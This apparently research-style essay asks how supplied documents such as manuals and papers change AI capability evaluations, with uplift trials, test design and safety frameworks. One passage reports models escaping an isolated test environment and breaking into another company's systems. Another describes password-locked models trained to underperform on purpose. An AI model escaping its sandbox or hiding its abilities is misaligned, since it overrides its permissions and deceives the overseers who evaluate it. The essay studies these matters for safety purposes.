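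Later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interleaved normal training on a filtered corpus with steps that push the model away from medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model level with an unfiltered one. This makes published weights more resistant to fine-tuning, but *Deep Ignorance* had already shown that a model can resist fine-tuning and still use a passage in its prompt.

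### What filtering still achieves

Filtering is still useful. A model without knowledge of a subject can't suggest a method to someone who doesn't know where to start, so the user has to find a good document first. The model also may not catch a missing step in a protocol the user found online. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the relevant passage could also read it without a model, which matters when judging how much the model contributes.

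A company that keeps its weights private can even benefit from its models' ability to use supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge, which has both benign and harmful applications, out of the model and keep it in a separate database. Only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, would get access to the database. Rathi and Radford propose a similar split, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. The developer could make the capable model by training the filtered one on the missing material, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

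Either arrangement controls only the provider's own copy of the knowledge. Anyone who already has the paper can paste it into the filtered model, so the protection is good for documents that are hard to obtain and weak for those in any university library. For easily obtained documents, the provider has to screen what users type, as Shumailov and colleagues said it would. Rathi and Radford think filtering would make that screening easier, because a model that lacks the background has to work through the subject in its written reasoning, which gives a monitor more to catch. Once the developer has published the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, where no provider can screen what they type.

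## What does a model add for a person who already has the manual?

Anyone who can paste a manual into a model can also read the manual. If the text contains everything needed to do harm, the person may not need the model, and a high score with the document in the prompt is weak evidence of danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use an abstract in the prompt, and they raise this objection to their own result. They expect a model that can search for harmful information to offer limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool directly.

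A document gain compares the same model with and without the document, so it doesn't show how much a model helps a person who already has the document. Answering the objection requires comparing people who have only the document with people who have both the document and a model.

### Uplift given a document

For a document D,

uplift given D = P(success with person, D and model) − P(success with person and D).

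The person has D in both cases, so whatever they could learn from reading it cancels out. The earlier example of the Tarn 40 bottling machine, with invented numbers, shows how this differs from a document gain. Working alone, a model gives the right restart procedure for 10 of 100 stoppages without the manual and for 85 with it, a document gain of 75 points. Three people now get the manual.

| Person with the manual | Clears the stoppage without the model | Clears it with the model | Uplift |
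|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance engineer | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Office worker, working by hand | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Office worker, with the model connected to the machine's controls | 30% | 85% | 55 points |

The same document gain can occur with an uplift of 2, 30 or 55 points. If the model had instead learned the manual in training, its document gain would be zero, but the office worker would still do 30 points better with the model. A tester who wants to know about misuse therefore needs both numbers, or at least an argument that connects them.

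Uplift can also be negative, because a person who trusts a model's wrong answer may do worse than with the manual alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Having the text and being able to use it

The usual reply to the objection is that few of the people who can get a manual can use it. A novice who opens a specialist protocol finds undefined terms, gaps where the author thought a step too obvious to write down, and references to other papers. A model can explain the terms, fill in the missing steps and bring the other papers together. This help matters most to someone with little training, and hardly at all to a state programme that employs the kind of people who write such protocols.

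People between novice and expert may gain the most from a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts in a neighbouring field may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. An engineer from another bottling plant, who knows hydraulics but not the Tarn 40, would be in this position.

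Even skilled people may want help when the manual doesn't quite fit their case, perhaps because it describes a different machine or assumes equipment they lack. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether its model GPT-5 could adapt an ordinary protocol for copying DNA. The model proposed changes to make the protocol more efficient and revised them over several rounds of experiments. This supports the claim that a model can go beyond the text it starts from. But a professional team worked with the model, so the result is better evidence about trained laboratories than about lone novices.

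Models are also good at working out what went wrong, at least in written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions and described the fault in technical language. A novice has to notice that something looks odd and then describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it.

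### Where an agent can do the work

In computer security, the person may not have to do any of this, because an agent can carry out the steps itself. CSIS points out that models can work directly with code, terminals and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, without step-by-step guidance from a skilled attacker.

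When the agent does everything, the person's own ability drops out of the first term of the formula, and

uplift given D ≈ s(M, D) − P(success with person and D).

Suppose an agent completes 5 per cent of a set of tasks without a guide and 50 per cent with it, while a novice reading the same guide completes 2 per cent. The document gain is 45 points, and the novice's uplift from using the agent is 48, so the novice benefits from nearly all of the model's improvement. An expert who could complete 60 per cent alone would have a lower success rate by handing the work to the agent, but might save months.

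Laboratory work still requires practical skill. The chance of success is roughly the chance that the instructions are right multiplied by the chance that the person can carry them out. If a model raises the chance of correct instructions from 30 to 90 per cent, but the person's chance of carrying them out stays at 10 per cent, the chance of success rises only from 3 to 9 per cent. Much of the skill depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. CSIS adds that a model can't supply materials or facilities either. It compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, to which a model adds only certain rungs.

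The evidence on people using models in security is thin. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a learner with no experience of testing systems for weaknesses who used an AI agent in security competitions. It reports that the agent made it easier to get started, but a case like this can't separate the agent's effect from the learner's own progress. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) states that it is still unclear how much language models improve people's performance on security tasks. A capability test with documents may be more informative about agents working alone than a study of novices asking a model questions.

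### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main work was a sequence of three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

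The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups could read textbooks and research papers, browse suppliers' websites and watch videos. They worked without guidance and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

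Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a measured uplift of minus 1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes in total, the trial could hardly detect anything short of a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they observed, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

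In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in the trial, including a pipetting exercise and a measurement task. They estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models somewhat reducing success and with models more than doubling it. People with models also got further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner on average.

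Participants could give documents to the models, and their four hours of training in using language models covered how to have one parse a document. They had access to thousands of papers and textbooks but received no protocol. The task descriptions stated only the goal, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of growth. The trial therefore measures uplift for people with whatever public documents they manage to find, which is close to the formula above when D is the open internet. It can't show what a model adds for someone who starts with the right manual. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better at growing cells, but those comparisons did not cover documents.

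Tacit knowledge explains only part of the weak result. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video shows how a technique looks. But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye: 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Assembling DNA involves more analysis on a screen, yet there the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, mistakes a novice had little chance of spotting. Better models, or a good protocol in the prompt, might have prevented some of these errors, so the trial offers little reassurance about later models.

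Those models are more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virus-recovery procedure. Only another trial could show how often a novice with that guidance succeeds at the bench. The company Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of such trials for more capable models.

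Even a large uplift in lab skill would not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgment, but it makes sense if would-be attackers also face other obstacles.

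### Studies on a computer

The results look very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and film, alternated between using only the internet and using both the internet and a choice of leading models. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks in one condition or the other.

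Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The table shows the average scores on four of the tasks. Where expert scores were available, the experts had used the internet but no models.

| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts |
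|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task in molecular biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | no data |
| A virology design task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | no data |

The result in the last row is the closest of these to uplift given a document, because both groups received the published paper on which the task was based. Novices without a model got well over half the marks, and having a model made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise, which is what one would expect if the objection is right.

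This result comes from one task with about 15 participants, all from the group that had studied science or engineering. The experimenters gave the paper to the people but not to the models, so the comparison doesn't show what a model with the paper in its prompt would have added. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and scored the final part on seven criteria instead of ten. The result is a reason to take the objection seriously for educated readers with a clear paper, but it doesn't show that uplift always vanishes once a person has the document.

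Participants' ratings, however, suggest that a model may still help a person who has the manual. The largest group, 35 per cent, found explanations of concepts most useful, and 25 per cent chose finding information. A manual largely removes the need for help with finding information, but explanations may remain as valuable as before. Responses written with models also corrected major errors an estimated 37 percentage points more often, and a manual does not check the reader's work.

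The novices often did worse than the models they used. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. An uplift study therefore has the same weakness as a capability test, because it measures what one group of users got out of the model. For work that a model can complete alone, the model's score with the document may be a better guide to what a determined user could achieve.

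Studies of written plans for attacks have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) distinguished between help with writing a new plan and help with improving an existing one. The second is closer to the situation of a person who already has a text. Their participants had limited technical education and planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only ordinary internet search on the first day and revised their plans with a model on the second. Another group never had a model, and a third had one from the start. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

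The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's teaching, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological scenarios. High-quality text therefore did not reliably mean that the model had made the person more capable. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without a model, so any estimated improvement in the revised plans includes the benefit of an extra day's work. The participants also started from their own plans, which are a poor substitute for an expert's manual.

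Results can also depend on the comparison group. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The Beam report describes a small trial that compared how much a pre-launch version of Beam and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices with their plans. That comparison addresses how much risk Beam adds to a world that already has Kimi K3, which is useful to Reflection when it decides on a release. Because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, Reflection concludes only that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the comparison itself can't show that because it had no group without a model. The trial also involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

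### Secret manuals and papers not yet written

Outside evaluators don't have some of the documents that matter. A company's internal maintenance handbook or a laboratory's unpublished protocol is unlikely to be in the training data, and an outside evaluator can't put it in the prompt. Testing the model without the document doesn't measure how well the model could use it.

The objection is strongest here, because the people who hold a confidential manual have usually been trained to follow it. They resemble the engineer whose uplift was two points. But someone who steals the manual or gets a leaked copy lacks the colleagues who would normally explain it, and a model might provide some of that explanation. An employee from another department could be in a similar position. No trial has measured this, and one would be hard to run without giving participants a realistic secret.

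Research published after a model is trained raises a different problem, since anyone can give the model the paper on the day it appears. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and found that 16 worked. A novice who gave a model that paper would gain little, because the work required expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS expects AI to add more for well-resourced laboratories and capable insiders, who already have most of those things.

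In security, the time between publication and use can be much shorter. When someone publishes a description of a flaw in common software, defenders need time to install the repair. A competent attacker might need three weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, while an agent reading the same description might need only an afternoon. The agent's uplift is close to zero if success means exploiting the flaw eventually, but it could be very large if success means exploiting it before most defenders have installed the repair. The evaluator therefore has to set a deadline for the formula to give a useful answer.

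### Does the capability belong to the model or to the document?

People who accept all the results so far could still disagree about what a model can do. One view is that if a skill disappears when the document is removed, it should be credited to the document. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against prompts that supply the capability itself fits this view. Without a rule like this, developers would have to restrict models for being good readers. On this view, responsibility lies with whoever wrote, published or failed to protect the manual, because the developer can't control a text that someone else holds.

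The other would point out that the same document gives very different results with different models. With identical skill documents and the same harness, GPT-5.5 passed more than three times as many SkillsBench runs as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the documents can't account for the difference. A manual may have been in public libraries for decades without enabling many people to do harm. If a new model lets thousands of people act on it, the change comes from the model, which its developer chose to release.

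Success rates can't settle whether the document or the model deserves the credit when the two help mostly in combination. Suppose a novice succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time with only the document, 5 per cent with only the model, 60 per cent with both and 0 per cent with neither. Removing either one lowers the success rate by 55 points. Crediting each with that drop would assign 110 points in total, when there are only 60 to divide. Most of the success comes from using the two together, since each alone adds only 5 points.

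The numbers can still inform a decision, because whoever is deciding controls only the document or the model. A developer can't recall documents already in circulation, so it should take them as given and ask what releasing the model would add, which in this example is 55 points. A journal editor considering a hazardous paper when capable models are already widely available should take the models as given, and the paper then adds 55 points. Either of them could prevent the same harm, so the editor's share of the responsibility doesn't reduce the developer's.

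This is a reason to count document-assisted performance in a release decision, but only for documents that the relevant actors could plausibly get. If a text is available in any university library, the developer should assume that a novice has it. If only a few trained engineers have it, the developer should estimate how much the model helps those engineers, and separately estimate the chance that the text reaches someone who needs more help with it.

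## How can a test be designed to count what documents unlock?

To measure how well a model performs with supplied documents, a developer has to choose the documents, and that choice can determine the result. The evaluator also has to show that a higher score came from the documents' content rather than from a longer prompt, a leaked answer or luck.

### The actor and the documents

The evaluator first specifies what a hypothetical person knows, how much time and money they have, and therefore which documents they could get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy that elicitation should match the resources of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave this link between elicitation and threat models a score of 75 per cent and asked for more detail on those resources. A list of the documents each actor could get would supply part of that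 detail.

To collect the documents a novice could supply, the evaluator could ask several people with no training in the subject to search for a week and hand over everything they find. An expert could then add documents that a novice could get but might overlook, because the test is meant to give an upper bound.

When a document is confidential, an expert can write a stand-in, such as a manual for an invented system of similar difficulty. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-written stand-ins for harmless subjects. A stand-in shows how well the model learns from that type of text, but not what the real text would unlock.

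The evaluator also has to decide how the document reaches the model. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task with no skill document, with documents selected by a person, and with a library from which the harness chooses. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the documents' content can help, and comparing the last two shows how much the agent loses by having to search. An attacker who knows the subject can also select documents, so a safety test should include the condition with selected documents.

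### The same tasks under four conditions

The model then attempts every task under four conditions, with the same harness, tools and number of attempts. The table adds two conditions to the earlier invented results for 100 Tarn 40 stoppages.

| Document in the prompt | Stoppages solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Coffee-machine manual of equal length | 8 |
| Tarn 40 manual without its worked examples | 60 |
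| Full Tarn 40 manual | 85 |

The coffee-machine manual lowered the score by two points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement from the documents. Removing the worked examples lowered the score by 25 points, but most of the improvement remained.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) came close to this design. The study used 56 tasks in data cleaning, database queries, statistics and reporting, and nine configurations of older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill document for each of the four types of work, and nobody edited them. Huang tested the full documents, versions missing either the worked examples or the reference notes, versions missing both, and an irrelevant document. The irrelevant document gave instructions for setting up office supplies, in the same format and within 1 per cent of the same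 length.

The models passed 68.3 per cent of the tasks with no document, 66.9 per cent with the office-supply instructions and 67.5 per cent with the full documents. None of the shortened versions made a significant difference either. So these documents didn't help, but the experiment doesn't show whether better ones would have. Huang left out expert-written documents, and the models could already do two-thirds of the tasks. An evaluator should therefore add a document that has already raised scores on similar work. If that has no effect either, the tasks may be unsuitable, or the agent may not be opening its files.

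Huang removed worked examples by deleting the sections that contained them. This leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but it shortens the document and can remove information that appears only in the examples. In the Kalamang grammar, much of the vocabulary was lost this way. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) instead listed the essential content of 88 skill documents from SkillsBench and rewrote each document in four ways. Two of the versions were meant to have the same level of detail, but only one of them included a worked example. Audits checked that the rewrites kept the essential content and added nothing unsupported. This method controls the content better than deletion does, but changes in wording, order and length could still affect the scores.

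### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What the difference contains |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant document against none | The effect of a longer prompt, with no teaching, reminding or copying |
| Full document against irrelevant one | Teaching, reminding and copying together |
| Full document against the version without examples | Copying from the examples, and anything else the model got from them |
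| Version without examples against irrelevant document | Teaching and reminding by the explanations, and copying of any answers they state |

None of these comparisons fully isolates copying, because a model can also learn a rule from examples. To find out how much the model copied, the evaluator can split the tasks between stoppages with codes like KVR, whose restart steps the Tarn 40 manual lists, and stoppages with codes like BLX, whose steps the model has to work out. If the manual raises the score only on the listed codes, the model is copying.

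To tell whether a manual taught the model a method or reminded it of one it already knew, the evaluator can add a test condition that replaces the manual with a hint naming the method but not explaining it, such as "Bleed the line in the usual way." If the hint alone produces most of the manual's gain, the manual mostly reminded the model.

The evaluator can also change the document and update the correct answers to match. Suppose the Tarn 40 manual now says to clear the stations from the inlet forwards. A model that follows the new order got it from the document. Some CL-bench documents work this way. However, a failure on an altered document is harder to interpret, because a model may fall back on its training even when it could have followed an unfamiliar rule that didn't contradict that training.

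### Keeping answers out

*SkillBuffBench* follows SkillsBench's rule that a document must serve a whole class of problems. Evaluators need this rule for any text they write or edit themselves. *SkillBuffBench* also hides the reference solutions, expected values and checking programs from the agent.

If a real manual prints the answer to a task, the evaluator should leave that page in and report the result for that task separately. An attacker who has the manual can read the answer, so deleting the page would make the test less realistic.

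A test of learning also needs tasks that the model can't do without the document. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to check this. The benchmark has 102 tasks that teach mostly through images, such as diagrams, illustrated manuals and video. In one type of task, the model has to classify a new specimen using labelled pictures of leaves or crystals.

For each task they had generated artificially, Chen and colleagues gave a fresh agent the question and the test case without the teaching material. If the agent solved it, they revised the task. They dropped any task that an agent could still solve after up to three rounds of revision.

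They later tested GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on 24 of the tasks. It solved 37.5 per cent of them with the teaching material and none without it. But it still got parts of the answers right unaided, meeting 41.4 per cent of the individual requirements, compared with 79.3 per cent with the material. Solving none of the 24 tasks also doesn't establish that it can never solve such tasks unaided, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would score zero on 24 independent tasks about 8 per cent of the time.

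One failed attempt without the document is weak evidence that an agent needs it. An agent that solves a task 30 per cent of the time without the document will fail a single attempt 70 per cent of the time, and the task will stay in the test. An evaluator who filters tasks this way should use several new attempts to measure the agent's score without the document.

The filter is useful for studying what a model learns from documents, but it would distort a release decision because it removes the dangerous tasks that the model can do unaided. These tasks count towards a capability threshold as much as any others, so the evaluator should keep them in the set used for the threshold.

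Passing the check doesn't rule out copying, since a model can need a document only because the answer is printed in it. GPT-5.1 solved almost no CL-bench tasks without their documents, yet Zhong and colleagues traced 71.6 per cent of the benchmark's rules about how an answer must look or proceed to explicit statements in the task or document.

The format of the document also affects the score. When Chen and colleagues turned the pictures in their 24 tasks into text, GPT-5.4's score doubled to 75 per cent. They tidied the material as they converted it, which may explain part of the gain, but an attacker could do the same. An evaluator who has only a scanned manual should therefore test the model with a clean transcription as well.

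### Paired differences and intervals

Because the same tasks appear in every condition, the evaluator can compare results task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing models, and the same method works for comparing documents. Let d be the score on one task with the relevant document minus the score on that task with the irrelevant one. For n independent tasks, the standard error of the average difference is

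√(variance of d / n),

and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with the irrelevant document and 52 with the relevant one. It solves 17 tasks only with the relevant document and 5 only with the irrelevant one. The average difference is 12 points, with an interval of about 3 to 21. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give an interval of about −2 to 26, which includes zero. Pairing the answers by task makes the estimate more precise because it removes variation in task difficulty.

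However, tasks that share a document are not independent. If the model misreads one paragraph, it may fail every task that depends on that paragraph. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Tripling the standard error in the example above would widen the interval to about −15 to 39 points. Ten questions on each of ten manuals therefore usually give a better estimate for manuals in general than a hundred questions on one.

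Repeating each task also helps, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Miller calculates that, if task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it. In an example with 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging repeated answers reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

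A result that is not statistically significant can still be consistent with a large effect. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), skill documents raised an agent's success rate in hacking competitions by 8.9 points across 180 runs, with an interval from −6.8 to 24.6. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain of 24 points, so a developer who wants to rule out danger has to consider the upper end. Huang's interval for the full documents compared with the irrelevant ones was much narrower, from −2.2 to 3.4 points, which rules out a large average gain from those documents.

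The hacking study suggests that documents add less when the environment gives the agent plenty of feedback. If this is right, a test environment with helpful error messages could hide how much a manual would help against a real target that reveals little.

The published result should identify the documents as well as the model. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR on certain agent tasks, where the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

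### Abilities hidden behind a password

Developers can't test every document, so they also use fine-tuning to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. To find out how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues built models in which they deliberately hid abilities.

Researchers trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on good answers without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

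Tasks with long answers, such as programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, needed very few demonstrations, and a single one often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others.

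Even here, demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less of the hidden ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but it worked less well in mathematics when the locked model was too weak to find correct answers to reward. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards.

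In every case, the ability was already in the weights, and the password released it without describing it, as the hint about bleeding the line did. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal existing skills that a document might elicit. It doesn't show that fine-tuning sets an upper bound on the new skills a document could teach. For example, a few demonstrations of how to restart the Tarn 40 can't convey the meaning of every letter in its code system, which the manual explains.

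Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning of this kind doesn't help estimate what a model gains from tools, the software around it or large training runs that teach it new skills. The same limit applies to what it gains from supplied documents.

The amount of training a model needs may offer a clue to whether it already had a skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that a latent ability may emerge with very little data. But accuracy can rise with more data whether training brings out an old skill or teaches a new one, so an evaluator can't tell which has happened from a rising score alone.

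An evaluator might try to get around the problem by fine-tuning the model on the document. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, each sentence named a fictional celebrity and then described them. The model was nearly perfect at picking the right name for a description when the sentences were in its prompt, but got almost none right after fine-tuning on them. The prompt also worked better for an invented mathematical procedure, especially with few examples.

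Lampinen and colleagues then had a model rephrase the material and draw further conclusions from it, and added the results to the training data. This greatly improved the fine-tuned model, which outperformed the prompted one in some tests. They used one older model and mostly artificial facts, but the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had resisted fine-tuning, also did well when given an abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a document is therefore a poor substitute for supplying it in the prompt, at least without these additions to the training data.

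### What a person can do and what an input can unlock

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. A test team stands in for the adversary and should be at least as capable. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model could perform if something in its normal inputs unlocked the ability. Here the evaluator replaces the model with a version that represents its worst plausible behaviour.

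A model can gain a skill from a document an attacker gives it or from one it reads in ordinary work. A test team can try the same manual an attacker would choose. But a company's agent may open thousands of files in its ordinary work, and one of them could give it a skill that nobody meant to provide. To cover this second risk, the evaluator has to sample the files the deployed agent will read, which may be quite different from those an attacker would look for.

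Fine-tuning may not be enough for generalization-bounding elicitation. Redwood Research imagines future models that learn by updating an internal state. Such a model might practise learning over a few days in training and then be able to learn over a month as well. Developers might be unable to train that longer skill directly, because training methods for such designs tend to break down on very long sequences. Fine-tuning would then fail to bring out an ability that the model could show in use.

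An experiment like the one with passwords couldn't settle the question, because it can only show whether elicitation reaches a level of performance that someone has already seen. The evaluator might have to give the model the month of reading and then test it. But in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, better training data closed much of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, so some apparent limits of fine-tuning may come from how people do it.

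### Twenty documents against three hundred

An evaluator can follow the whole design and still choose the wrong documents. Suppose each candidate document has a probability p of unlocking a task, independently of the others. The chance that none of n documents works is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that a given document works, is 1 per cent, an evaluator who tries 20 documents sees no success with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. An actor who tries 300 finds at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. So the evaluator will most likely report no effect, and the actor will later find one. After 20 failures, the evaluator can rule out only values of p above about 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

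Real documents are not independent. Many manuals repeat one another, and copies of the same text amount to one trial. If the actor's 300 documents were ten copies each of 30 texts, the chance of success would fall from 0.95 to 0.26. But people also choose documents deliberately, which can raise the chance. An actor can learn from each failure, follow the references in a promising paper and look for the missing step.

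The actor also has to be able to tell when an attempt has worked. In computer security, a working attack is often obvious within seconds, so trying 300 documents is realistic. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and a failure may have many causes, so the calculation overstates what a lone actor could do.

Testers can make up for much of the difference in numbers by having experts choose the documents. If a specialist can pick documents that each have a 15 per cent chance of working, 20 of them have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that works, slightly better than the actor's chance with 300 random ones. But the specialist may have blind spots, and a text that a person finds tedious may suit a model well. A sensible test would use several specialists and add some documents that a model has found by searching.

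The evaluator can also learn more about each document by running the task with it several times. Suppose the best of the 20 documents leads to success in 10% of runs. A single run with it will probably fail, but ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. After seeing a success, the evaluator can improve that document or look for others like it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from such small probabilities. They worked with prompts, but the statistics could apply to documents. If input i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success in one run of each is

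1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few inputs with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this total. Jones and colleagues therefore took the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fitted a line to them on a transformed scale and extended the line to a much larger number of inputs. Their misuse forecasts used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of them were within a factor of ten of the true value.

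A factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that the test inputs and later inputs come from the same source, so a forecast based on public web pages can't account for a leaked internal manual. In most cases, Jones and colleagues read the small probabilities directly from the model's calculations, which is much harder to do for an agent that works through a long task with tools.

Fine-tuning also narrows the search. If a skill is already in the weights, training on a few good demonstrations may bring it out, so the evaluator doesn't need to find the particular document that would have done the same. The evaluator can then concentrate on documents that might teach the model something new.

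To account for documents that nobody tested, the developer needs a safety margin, adding safeguards while the measured score is still some distance below the threshold. Results on similar tasks can suggest how large the margin should be, but a margin equal to the average gain would have been too small for 11 of the 18 pairings in SkillsBench.

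## What do current safety frameworks and model reports require and disclose?

Whether a model is tested with supplied documents depends partly on what the developer has promised in its safety framework, the published policy that sets its capability thresholds. The results appear in model reports, but outside readers can judge them only if the developer also describes the test conditions.

### A policy with no rule on elicitation

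Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research in fields such as AI itself. None is specifically about cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do, which in every case is to make a "strong argument" that the model won't lead to catastrophic harm.

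The policy has no rule on elicitation, on the tools or search access a model should have in a test, or on supplied documents. The word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks for an argument and lets whoever makes the argument choose the evidence. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ a lot.

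Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. An evaluator could interpret this to include tests in which the model is given manuals and protocols, but could also keep the promise by running only tests without such documents.

Earlier versions were more specific, as the changelog shows.

| Version | What Anthropic required of its capability tests |
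|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Specifics such as spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the threshold |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Elicitation that matches the expected efforts of potential adversaries, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A description of the evaluations and their results, with no rule on elicitation |

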